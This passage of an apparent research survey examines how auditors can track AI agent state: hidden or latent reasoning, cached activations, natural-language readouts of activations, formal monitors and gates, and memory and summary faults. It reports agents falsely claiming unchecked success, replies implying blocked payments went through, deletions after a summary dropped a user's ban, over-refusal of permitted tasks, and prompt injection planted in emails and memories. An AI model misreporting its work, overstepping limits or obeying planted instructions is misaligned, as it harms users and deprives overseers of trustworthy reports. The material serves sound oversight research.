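Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with three commercial chat products in November 2025. Gemini 3's displayed reasoning summary showed the model choosing "GALAXY" in its first turn. When the player guessed A, the model answered that the word had no A, because its reasoning now used "JUNGLE". The first turn's reasoning was gone, and the model had evidently chosen a new word.

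Discarding reasoning in this way was common practice until recently. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the GPT-5.5 period in mid-2026, describes a conversation where each step passes on its input and output but not its reasoning. The large companies have since added ways to keep the reasoning. OpenAI now returns it in encrypted form to the developer's program, which can send it back with a setting that makes reasoning from all earlier turns available to the model. According to OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, this setting works only with GPT-5.6 and newer. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini, where the developer must return encrypted reasoning state for the model to keep its full context.

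Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the most detail about when reasoning is lost. Recent Claude models can build on earlier reasoning if the developer's program sends it back unchanged, along with everything that came before it. If the program switches to a model that can't read the reasoning, the server leaves it out and the new model answers without it. The same happens when a model refuses a request and a fallback model takes over. The visible conversation looks the same whether or not the server drops the reasoning, but the server's response lists the reasoning blocks it dropped, so an auditor can detect the loss if the harness saves that list.

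The rules vary between customers of the same model. Anthropic applies preserved thinking to Claude Opus 5.5 only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. An auditor therefore needs the account's settings as well as the model's name. These are all developer interfaces, and a chat application built on one may still discard the reasoning.

The Hangman result for plain models thus still applies to agents that discard their reasoning, but no longer to every current agent. Retaining the reasoning, however, creates a new difficulty for auditors. The reasoning is text on the company's servers, but the shop that runs the refund agent holds only an encrypted copy, much like the encrypted summary that Codex keeps after compaction.

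Retained reasoning can also carry information that someone has deleted from the rest of the conversation. Anthropic tells developers who delete secrets or injected text from a conversation to also delete every reasoning block after the material first appears. If the shop erased a customer's card number from the transcript but kept the later reasoning, the agent could still act on the number.

### State passed on as vectors

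Some state is never written as text. At each step, a model computes a vector of thousands of numbers, and the token it writes conveys very little of that vector. An agent can keep more of this information by passing on the vectors themselves. A latent memory saves vectors and inserts them into a later context in place of text. A server that reuses its KV cache passes vectors from one request to the next. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its own vector back in as the next input without choosing a token.

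A cache normally holds no information beyond the transcript, because the server could recompute the same vectors from the same text. Shkolnikov's argument depends on this. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment where it is not true. The researchers add a vector representing some concept to the middle layers of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processes the first message and reply. They then stop adding the vector, keep the cache, and ask the model whether anyone has injected a concept. The text of the first turn is fixed, so the model can't infer the answer from anything it wrote. *Latent Introspection* reports that models can still detect the earlier injection, so the information must have come from the cached vectors. Two agents with identical transcripts can therefore be in different states if something altered the computation of one of them.

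Ordinary software can cause such a mismatch by accident. Suppose the refund agent's prompt says "approval: pending", and the supervisor then approves. To save time, the harness might change that field and recompute only the vectors for the changed words. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) shows why this is risky. When a model reads a field, it computes what follows from the field and stores the conclusion in the vectors of later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. When it makes a decision, it uses the stored conclusion and hardly uses the field. The researchers compared a stale cache with one where they refreshed only the field, one where they recomputed everything after the field, and one they built from scratch with the new text. Refreshing only the field changed little, and the field's own vectors accounted for less than 1 percent of the decision.

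In the refund case, a log of the prompt would show "granted" while the model acted on "pending". The reverse is worse, because the agent might still pay after a supervisor withdrew her approval. Cached vectors can also remain after a rollback restores the text. The guard from the earlier theory section would still block the payment, because it reads the approval field directly instead of using the model's vectors.

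An auditor may not be able to trace a decision to particular cached vectors, because it may be spread over many of them. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies a model that has to choose one of several acceptable numbers. An edit inside one layer changed its answer from 17 to 15. The researchers then swapped selected cached vectors between the edited and unedited runs. Copying the edited vectors from layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run cut the model's preference for 17 from 0.390 to 0.104 nats, but the answer was still 17. Each of the three sets of vectors they tried was enough to restore 17 in the edited run, but none alone produced 15 in the unedited run. An auditor who checked only whether the answer changed would have missed the effect of layers 32 and 33 on the unedited run.

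### Reasoning without words

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to switch between writing and latent reasoning. The model writes a marker to enter latent mode. From then on, the input at each step is the previous step's last-layer vector:

input at step *t* = *h*ₜ₋₁

After at least four such steps, it can write another marker and return to text. The finished model solved 79.3 percent of MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, using 1,721 tokens on average. A version that wrote out all its reasoning solved 80.6 percent, using 2,079 tokens on average. The switching model therefore still wrote out most of its reasoning.

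Yang and colleagues tested whether the latent steps matter by rerunning the model, with changes, on problems it had solved correctly using those steps.

| Change at the latent steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Replace each vector with zeros | 33.3% |
| Replace each vector with a random one of equal length | 90.5% |
| Skip the latent steps | 81.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent steps perform important calculations specific to each problem. Replacing the vectors at these steps with zeros lowered the score by 66.7 points, so what enters there can affect the answer. But replacing them with random vectors lowered it by only 9.5 points, which is evidence against the idea that the original vectors carried the reasoning. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to the original, so the replacement keeps the original's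 length and almost nothing else. If the model had stored an intermediate result in the original vector, replacing it should have made many more answers wrong.

A simpler explanation is that zeros are unlike any input in the model's training and disrupt what comes next. Yang and colleagues reply that a random vector of the right length preserves the local geometry. That may explain why the model still works with a random vector, but it also means the model doesn't need the original vector's particular contents. The latent step can still use the written problem through attention, so it might add some computation even when its input is random.

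Skipping the steps lowered accuracy by 19 points, twice as much as the random vectors did, but the sample may be too small for this difference to mean much. All the percentages fit a set of 21 problems. If that was the number, the model lost 14 correct answers with zeros, two with random vectors and four with skipping. Across all the problems tested, including ones the model got wrong, accuracy was 72 percent with random vectors and 70 percent with skipping. A more informative test would insert the vector from a different problem. If the model then made errors that matched the other problem, the vector would have to contain information specific to that problem.

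The vectors were not very readable either. Yang and colleagues applied the model's usual output calculation to each latent vector to see which words ranked highest. The top-ranked item was always the marker for leaving latent mode. At the first latent step, lower-ranked words sometimes fitted the subject, such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle" for a trigonometry problem. They describe this evidence as qualitative and warn against treating it as a reconstruction of the reasoning. An auditor might learn from such words that the refund agent's latent state related to payments, but not whether that state recorded the first payment as successful.

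The markers are more useful, because they record in plain text when the model entered and left latent mode. An auditor could at least identify the decisions that followed unwritten reasoning. A shop could also forbid the agent from using latent mode between a payment timeout and the next payment request.

### Translating activations into text

A *natural language autoencoder* tries to produce a readable description of an activation vector. It consists of two language models that researchers train together:

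1. The first model receives a vector from the model under study and writes a description in English.
2. The second model reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
3. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, and teaches the second to rebuild it more accurately.

The idea is that a description must contain much of the information in the vector if another model can rebuild the vector from it.

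*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether such descriptions reveal things that a model doesn't report when asked. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog post's author or the period of a passage from an old book. They gave it either the text itself or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

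That result is promising, but the model that writes the description may supply some of the knowledge. If the vector conveys only that a post uses a lot of slang, the describing model could infer that the author is young. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the general concern that a description may draw on the describing model's processing rather than that of the model under study. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* ran into a similar problem, since observers could read beliefs from an untrained network that hadn't learned to form them.

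Rebuilding a vector accurately from its description also doesn't prove that the description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses descriptions of a model as believing it is being tested. Even if such a description appears for test prompts but not for ordinary ones, and editing the vector changes the model's behaviour, the vector might represent only that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. Those features occur in the same prompts, so the experiment would give the same result. The description would reliably identify a state but might explain it wrongly.

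Better controls can at least show that a reading depends on the activation vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a different method, which ranks a list of candidate phrases by how well each matches an activation. As a control, the researchers keep the same candidates but swap in an activation from elsewhere. If the ranking stayed the same, it would reflect the candidates and not the model's state.

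*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tests the case closest to the refund agent. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B reads emails and other material in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it sometimes obeys them by making an unsafe tool call. Sinha compared 141 attacked cases in which the agent obeyed with 99 in which it didn't, using only information from before the call. A monitor's score is the probability that it ranks a random unsafe case above a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

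| What the monitor reads before the tool call | Score |
|---|---|
| Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder | 0.570 |
| The activations themselves | 0.853 |
| Word frequencies in the visible text | 0.855 |

The activations contained a useful signal, but the monitor could recover very little of it from the descriptions. A simple classifier that counted words in the prompt did as well as the activation monitor. When Sinha split the data so that no monitor trained and tested on the same user task, the activation monitor scored 0.795 and the word-count classifier scored 0.780. A team that reported only the activation result might have thought it had found a hidden decision that no one could have predicted from the transcript.

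The choice of examples matters too. Another classifier trained on descriptions, from a mix of attacked and clean cases, scored 0.934 when it could use the step at which the agent acted and 0.556 when it could use only earlier steps. Activations did outperform text at detecting whether an attack was present (1.000 against 0.908), but the shop can't learn from this whether the agent will obey. Sinha's agent is also small by current standards, and each run had only three steps.

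### Written reasoning as evidence of state

If activations are hard to translate, an auditor may prefer to rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The written steps can be the state that the network uses, as in the small transformer of Zhang and colleagues, but they can also leave things out. A model may compute part of an answer while it writes filler, such as a row of dots, that reveals nothing about the calculation. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) investigates this in DeepSeek V3. The researchers copy the cached vectors for the filler from one problem into another and then let the model produce its next token.

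Training could widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. If the shop penalised the refund agent for writing "I'll skip the order check", the agent might learn to skip the check without saying so. A log of tool calls would show the missing check either way, so the shop should base the penalty on the log.

Models may also come to need written reasoning less. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes the models harder to oversee.

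Written reasoning remains useful evidence when a tester can show that an action depends on it. Suppose the refund agent writes "the first payment failed" and then requests a second payment. A tester could change the sentence to "the first payment went through" and rerun the step many times. If the requests stopped, that would show the sentence influenced the decision. If they continued just as often, the decision probably came from something else in the context, such as the timeout message. With encrypted reasoning, only the company that holds the key can make this edit, but an outside auditor can still remove the reasoning and see whether the agent requests a second payment.

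## Experiments on agents with explicit states and restricted transitions

If nobody can reliably tell from a model's activations whether it treats a refund as paid, the harness can record that fact instead. In the agents in this section, ordinary code stores the current state and controls which state may follow, while the language model works within the current state. The model can write anything to the customer, but the case moves from "approved, unpaid" to "payment sent" only when the code detects a payment call that its rules allow.

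Many of the ideas behind these experiments came from two systems. StateFlow (Wu et al., 2024) treats a task as a finite-state machine that a developer defines in advance, with prompts and tool calls attached to each state. AgentSpec (2025) uses rules instead of a map of the task. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to test and a response. For example, a shop could write a rule that checks for a supervisor's approval whenever the agent requests a refund, and rejects the request if there is none.

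### Checking a call before it runs

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforces rules about the order of calls. In one of their test cases, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a camera and gives her order number. Suppose the agent requests the order's details before finding out who she is. Agent-C then works as follows:

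1. It reads the tool's name and arguments as the model writes them. If an argument has the wrong type, the model has to rewrite it.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the list of calls so far, and turns the list and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A solver called Z3 determines whether any continuation of the run could still obey the rules.
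5. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards it and the model tries again. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message.

The rule that stops this call says that whenever the agent requests an order's details, at some time *t*, it must have identified the order's owner at an earlier time *t′*:

∀*t* [details(*t*) ⇒ ∃*t′* < *t* (identify(*t′*) ∧ customer(*t′*) = owner(*t*))]

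A rule can also require a later call. This is a liveness property, so Agent-C checks for unmet requirements only when the agent tries to finish.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customers of a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the rules, whether or not it completed the task. With Agent-C, conformance was 100 percent for every model in both domains.

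| Domain and model | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Shop, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

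Perfect conformance is expected, because Agent-C refuses any call that would break the rules it has been given. A lower score would mostly point to a bug. An agent that never looked up an order would also obey the rule above. The utility figures are more informative, but part of the gain comes from how utility is defined, because an unrestricted agent gets no credit for a task it completed while breaking a rule. Even with Agent-C, every model failed more than half of the airline tasks. On those tasks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec (38.7 percent utility) than with Agent-C, but AgentSpec let more violations through.

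The case for Agent-C is stronger when customers are dishonest. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 tasks for each domain in which the customer wants something forbidden. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4 percent of the shop tasks. One customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and the model tried to send it there even though its prompt prohibited this. With Agent-C, no model did any of the harmful things the researchers had listed. However, the checks increased the average time for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

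### Estimating the risk ahead

Agent-C accepts a call as long as the run could still obey the rules, so it may step in too late when the agent is already likely to break one. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the robot walks out to fetch a parcel, it hasn't broken the rule, but a good monitor would already detect a higher risk that it will.

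ProbGuard describes the situation with a few yes/no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. From recorded runs, ProbGuard counts how often each state follows each other state and estimates the transition probabilities:

P(*j* after *i*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of recorded transitions from *i* to *j*, *n*ᵢ is the number of transitions out of *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of transitions that make physical sense. Adding 1 prevents a possible transition from getting a probability of zero just because it didn't occur in the sample.

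At each step, ProbGuard works out the current state and the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe one. In the paper's example, this probability is 0.86 when the robot plans to leave with the stove on. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the model's prompt. It can also be set to stop the robot. The researchers tested both responses on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini.

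| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, at least 87 percent of runs ended safely but with the task unfinished. Many of those tasks would have succeeded without a monitor, since the robot completed 59.4 percent of them that way. Warnings kept the robot much more useful but failed to prevent about a third of the unsafe runs.

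Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, whose driver is not a language model, and there they measured false alarms directly. The monitor raised alarms on none of the safe drives at a threshold of 0.3, on 75 percent of them at 0.5, and on all of them at 0.7. The longest advance warning, 38.66 seconds, came at 0.7, but alarms at that threshold could not be used to tell unsafe drives from safe ones.

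The estimates also depend on which facts define a state, because ProbGuard assumes that the future depends only on the current state. Suppose the refund agent's monitor records only whether a supervisor has approved the refund and whether the payment company has confirmed it. The monitor then can't distinguish a payment call that timed out from one the agent hasn't tried to make, although a new payment is far riskier after a timeout. More data wouldn't fix this. The researchers also used only 30 runs per task, whereas their strongest statistical guarantee would need between 530 and about 100,000 in the household tests.

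### Evidence that a task is finished

Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, deals with a different failure, in which an agent that nobody is watching reports a success it never checked. A language model first turns the goal into a series of states. Each has a gate, which is a command that must run and pass before the agent can move on. In a coding task, for example, the gate might run a set of tests. The agent then works in short sessions:

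1. A fresh session of the model loads a file containing the goal, the states, the current position and the history. It remembers nothing else from earlier sessions.
2. The model does one piece of work, such as editing a function.
3. The harness runs the gate and records the result.
4. If the gate passes, the agent moves to the next state. Otherwise it tries a fix, and after too many failures it stops and reports that it is stuck.
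5. The harness saves the file and commits it to version control.

This suits an auditor well because only the file and the working environment pass from one session to the next, and version control keeps every earlier copy of the file.

Deng proves that an agent that reaches "done" has met its goal, provided that no gate passes when its condition is false, the agent cannot reach "done" without passing the gates, and the gates together cover the whole goal. The last requirement is the difficult one because a model writes the plan that defines the gates. In early tests, a weak model turned a goal about a file called hello.py into gates that checked hellopy.py. Another goal required a function to reject five kinds of dangerous file path, but the plan checked only for a general error, and the agent passed that check with one line of code. Deng then added an audit that runs before the work starts.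 A short script checks the plan against the goal's wording for missing file names, tests and prohibitions, and a second model checks for subtler gaps.

The main test used 20 small coding tasks with traps and 50 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. Three models attempted each task five times, for a total of 1,050 runs per system. Goal-Autopilot falsely claimed success in 0.95 percent of runs, compared with 25.05 percent for StateFlow and 8.10 percent for Reflexion, in which an agent reflects on its failures and tries again.

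Goal-Autopilot rarely made false claims, but it also completed few tasks. It solved none of the SWE-bench Lite problems in 750 attempts, each with a ten-minute limit, and 27 percent of the trap tasks. In 866 of the 1,050 runs, the plan audit stopped the agent before it did any work, so it had no chance to make a false claim. Among the 184 runs that got past the audit, Goal-Autopilot made ten false claims, or about 5 percent. StateFlow, the system it was compared with, had no such audit. The experiment is therefore better evidence about refusing doubtful plans than about gates, although Deng argues that the comparison isolates the effect of the gates because both systems use state machines. In a smaller pilot, the audit also blocked 7 of 35 runs that would have produced correct work.

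### Guidance between tool calls

Some procedures go wrong long before the agent makes a call that a monitor would block. A telephone company's agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and then check that it worked, without changing anything in the company's database. PolicyGuide, by Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), addresses such cases. A language model first converts the company's written policy into a graph, and the researchers check it by hand. Then, each time the customer writes:

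1. A second model, called the verifier, receives the policy, the graph, the conversation and the recorded position of each open request.
2. Starting from that position, it judges whether the condition at the current node holds. The customer's word is enough for a choice or for consent, but eligibility requires a tool result.
3. It follows the graph until it reaches a condition that doesn't hold.
4. Code saves the new position and lists the account-changing tools that the agent may now use.
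5. The harness adds an instruction for the missing step to the agent's context.

In the cracked kettle example, the verifier might confirm that the order exists, stop at the approval node and tell the agent to ask a supervisor.

If the agent tries to make an unauthorised change anyway, the harness removes the call and runs the verifier again. It does this only once per customer message, so if the agent immediately repeats the call, the call goes through. This would be a poor safeguard for the refund agent, whose most likely serious mistake is to repeat a payment call. Kang and colleagues describe the scheme as advisory and don't claim that it guarantees compliance.

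They tested it with GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it in all four attempts. The success rate rose from 46.0 to 62.0 percent for the airline and from 19.3 to 61.4 percent for the telephone company. For the shop it rose from 59.6 to 61.4 percent, which was not statistically significant. The telephone company's larger gain makes sense because 54 percent of its requirements specify an order of steps, compared with less than 5 percent in the other two domains.

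Further tests on 40 of the telephone tasks suggest that the graph and the verifier each depend on the other. The agent alone succeeded in 25 percent of the tasks. Adding the graph to its prompt raised this to 32.5 percent, and adding a verifier without the graph raised it to 35 percent. The full system reached 67.5 percent. In the shop, giving the agent the graph without a verifier cut its success rate from 57.5 to 35 percent.

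### Showing, telling and enforcing

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) studied the strength of control more directly by keeping the model and tasks the same and varying only how the recorded state reached the agent. Each test was a simulated project with 5 to 18 steps, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order, some of which depended on others. Across 44 messages, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and changed some of the dependencies.

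The user also tested the agent with tricky messages. Two requested a step before its prerequisites were complete. Two others mentioned a finished step and supplied a new work-order number, but didn't ask the agent to redo the step. Another asked about the cancelled step. One did order the agent to repeat a step.

The harness gives each step one of four statuses: to do, blocked, done or cancelled. A step becomes done only when the harness gets a *receipt*, which contains the step's completion code and the work-order number of the current request. If the agent merely says it has finished, or shows an old receipt, the status doesn't change. In the main experiment the agent writes the receipt itself, as a stand-in for doing the work. In a later version with real tool calls, the tool produces it.

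Zhang and colleagues compared four levels of control:

- With the *transcript*, the agent sees only the project plan and the conversation.
- With the *checklist*, the harness also adds an accurate list of every step's status to each message.
- With *directives*, a model identifies the step that the user means, and the harness adds an instruction such as "already done".
- With *enforcement*, the agent gets the same instruction, and the harness also refuses a receipt for any step that is blocked, cancelled, or done without an order to repeat it.

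For directives and enforcement, the agent's own model extracted the steps and dependencies from the plan, so the recorded state could contain mistakes. The checklist showed the true state. A conversation counted as a success only if the agent carried out every valid request exactly once and did nothing else. The table gives the success rates for ten-step projects, each based on 128 conversations.

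| Level of control | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directives | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist had a weak effect, so a correct field in the context gives auditors poor evidence that the agent acted on it. In one conversation, the user mentioned an insurance step that was already complete. The agent wrote that it was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and booked it again.

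To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 of these moments with Qwen3-235B and no written reasoning. With only the transcript, the model repeated the finished step 21 percent of the time. It usually checked that the prerequisites were complete but never considered whether the step itself was. Adding the checklist lowered the repetition rate to 10 percent, and a direct instruction lowered it to 1 percent. Erasing the agent's earlier receipt from the conversation raised the rate to 79 percent. The agent evidently relied more on its own past output than on an accurate list from the harness. In a related test, agents succeeded in 70 percent of conversations when they kept their own unchecked list, and in 55 percent when they had the accurate one.

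The success rate under enforcement is very weak evidence about the agent. Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent with a simple program that booked every request, and it succeeded 99 percent of the time behind the gate. The gap between directives and enforcement depends partly on the scoring, which counts a receipt as a booking even if the agent quotes it while refusing. Under a more lenient rule, the gap was no longer statistically significant for Qwen3-235B.

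The ordering held when the larger model used real tool calls, with success rates of 34, 62, 96 and 98 percent. When the user asked for a blocked step, the smaller model sometimes carried out the prerequisites unasked and then the step itself. This defeated the purpose of the gate, which allowed every call because each step was eligible by the time the agent reached it. A stricter gate that admitted only the requested step raised the success rate from 88 to 96 percent.

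### Where stronger enforcement did harm

Enforcement depends on the model that matches each request to a step. In 64 conversations, Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests. The matching was still right about 97.6 percent of the time, but success fell from 100 to 78 percent under enforcement and from 92 to 58 percent under directives. Success with the checklist barely changed, at 61 percent, which was now slightly better than with directives.

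Most of the errors came from a single phrase in the user's request, "the major equipment acquisition". The matcher chose a neighbouring step, and the harness reported that the work was already done or blocked, so the agent skipped a step it should have carried out. When the agent had only the transcript, it interpreted the phrase correctly.

Errors in the stored state do similar damage. Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted it, for example by marking unfinished steps as done. Success under enforcement fell from 98 percent to 72 percent with an average of 0.8 errors per conversation, and to 41 percent with an average of 1.9.

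Enforcement did the clearest harm on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent recognises from free text that it is time to do something. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63 percent with the transcript alone and 72 percent with either the checklist or the directives. Enforcing the matcher's judgement lowered the score to 55 percent, because the gate blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct. The larger model scored 77 percent with the checklist and 70 to 72 percent with the gates.

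On τ²-bench's airline tasks, by contrast, enforcement raised the larger model's success rate from 39 to 54 percent. It didn't help the smaller model, which rarely attempted a forbidden change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement helps when the recorded state is enough to determine whether an action is wrong and such errors are common. For the refund agent, a gate is well suited to checking whether the shop has already paid, but poorly suited to judging whether the photo shows a crack.

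A correct refusal can also mislead people. Of 86 bookings that the gate refused from the smaller model, 70 came in replies that read as if the work was complete. A customer could be told that the money is on its way when the gate has just blocked the payment, and an auditor who read only the conversation would also be misled. When the agent was told about the refusal in the same turn, there were no such replies among 89 refusals.

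### Restriction and flexibility

Restricting an agent doesn't have to make it much less useful. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) turn each rule into a small finite-state machine that advances with every action and blocks any call that would permanently break the rule. They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains. Without rules, the agent completed 91 percent of the permitted tasks but avoided only 32 percent of the forbidden ones.

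Putting the rules in the prompt raised the share of forbidden tasks the agent avoided to 94 percent but cut the share of permitted tasks it completed to 64 percent. When a second language model judged each call, the agent avoided 98 percent of the forbidden tasks but completed only 24 percent of the permitted ones. With the finite-state machines, it avoided 98 percent and completed 90 percent. Much of the drop in completed tasks that usually comes with restrictions was thus due to models refusing too much. The agent with the rules in its prompt did especially badly on long procedures, completing only 18 percent of permitted tasks with ten or more rules.

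SOPBench makes this easier than it is in real life, because it supplies each procedure as a graph, whereas most companies write their policies in prose. Models are getting useful at translating such policies into rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the shop's policy, and a small agent scored the same with those rules as with handwritten ones. But they tried this on only one policy, and the tasks may never have tested a rule that the model got wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models extracted at least 99.5 percent of the initial dependencies correctly, but they were less reliable when the user changed the plan partway through. The smaller model registered the removal of a prerequisite only 68 percent of the time.

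Even a correct translation into states and transitions can omit situations the agent may meet. PolicyGuide's graph for each company stays fixed, and Goal-Autopilot writes its plan before the agent has looked into the task. Suppose a customer with a cracked kettle asks for a better model and offers to pay the difference. If the shop's state machine covers only refunds, the harness must refuse the request, pass it to a human or let the agent act outside the state machine.

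Letting the list of states grow during the task would help, but a proof completed before deployment doesn't cover states the agent adds afterwards. An agent that can add its own transitions might also add one that bypasses a guard. Zhang and colleagues let the user cancel steps and change dependencies but keep the four statuses and their rules fixed. In the kettle example, the shop could similarly let the agent add an "exchange" state but keep every payment behind the original guard.

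### What a conformance score leaves out

*Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) raises the objection that formal monitors cover few attack patterns. Xiao and colleagues' results show some of what a monitor can miss. They checked recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material the agent reads. Their rules reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. Of the attacks the rules missed, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others changed what it wrote in its reply. The rest led to tool calls with legitimate values, so the monitor had nothing suspicious to detect.

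Conformance scores have the same gaps because they count only violations of written rules, and only in events the harness records. Agent-C could score 100 percent even if its agent promised a customer that the money would arrive tomorrow, because its rules apply to tool calls and not to what the agent tells people.

Checking only the final result also doesn't show whether an agent followed the required steps. PolicyGuide compared runs that had ended correctly with the order of steps that the telephone company's policy requires, which two of its researchers had worked out independently. The agent had followed every required step in 35.4 percent of the successful runs without guidance and 63.4 percent of those with PolicyGuide.

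We also learn little from these tests about the refund agent's timeout. The tools in Zhang and colleagues' experiment never fail, and Agent-C assumes that the tools' data are consistent and that no other process changes them. If a confirmation is lost and the record is still marked "unpaid", a gate that checks only that record would allow a second payment, and the run would still count as fully conformant.

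## Fault experiments: summaries, stored memories and rollbacks

The gates in the last section rely on the stored record, which can be wrong for reasons other than a lost confirmation. An agent that runs for days also summarises its context, merges its memories and returns to earlier checkpoints. Each of these operations can damage state, even state that anyone can read. Shah and Kathrotia noted that a transfer between stores can admit unchecked content, lose part of what it rewrites, or restore an earlier state incompletely.

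### Unchecked content

An agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, and some of it contains instructions. If the agent saves those instructions to memory, they can affect later sessions. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient in expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a default rule. In a later session, the user asks for a routine summary. The agent writes it correctly except for the recipient, so the task looks like a success, and the note that caused the error isn't in that session's conversation.

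*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, for this effect. For every class of attack, some of the planted memories changed the agent's behavior in a later session, with no further action by the attacker. The rates count only attacks that had already planted something in memory, so they don't show how often an attack works from start to finish. Hermes was more exposed to the subtler attacks. It saves more freely and copies its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. OpenClaw's design is also easier to audit, because the search call shows when an old memory entered the run.

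Testing whether the agent's work succeeds doesn't solve this. As Shah and Kathrotia point out, code that passes its tests can still come from an untrusted source or do something unauthorised. The harness can at least label each item with its source when it arrives. If harm has already occurred, *MemAudit* (2026) looks for the cause by estimating how much each stored memory contributed to the harmful action and checking for entries that fit badly with the rest. It then ranks the suspect memories for removal. Removing them made attacks substantially less successful in two test settings. But somebody has to notice the harm first, and in the expense example the user might not.

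### Rewriting: summaries

Compaction can remove an instruction even when there is no attacker. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies "side constraints", which are instructions that limit how an agent carries out a task, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". Removing one does not change the task's goal, so a summary that omits it can still read as a good account of the work.

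In an experiment prompted by a reported incident, researchers asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before this compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

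The summary had dropped the ban in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails. The agent therefore deleted emails in 37 percent of sessions where the summary omitted the ban and 8 percent of those where it kept it. The lost ban doesn't fully explain the deletions, since the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the ban in the first message after compaction. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. The before-and-after comparison is also imperfect, because the push to continue came only after compaction.

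The larger test puts 15 constraints, one at a time, into long records of chat, tool use and online research. A language model judges whether the summary still contains the constraint. On average, the compactors kept 17 percent of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its rate ranged from 6.7 to 98 percent depending on the conditions. Constraints on how to reach an answer, such as a required verification step, were kept least often.

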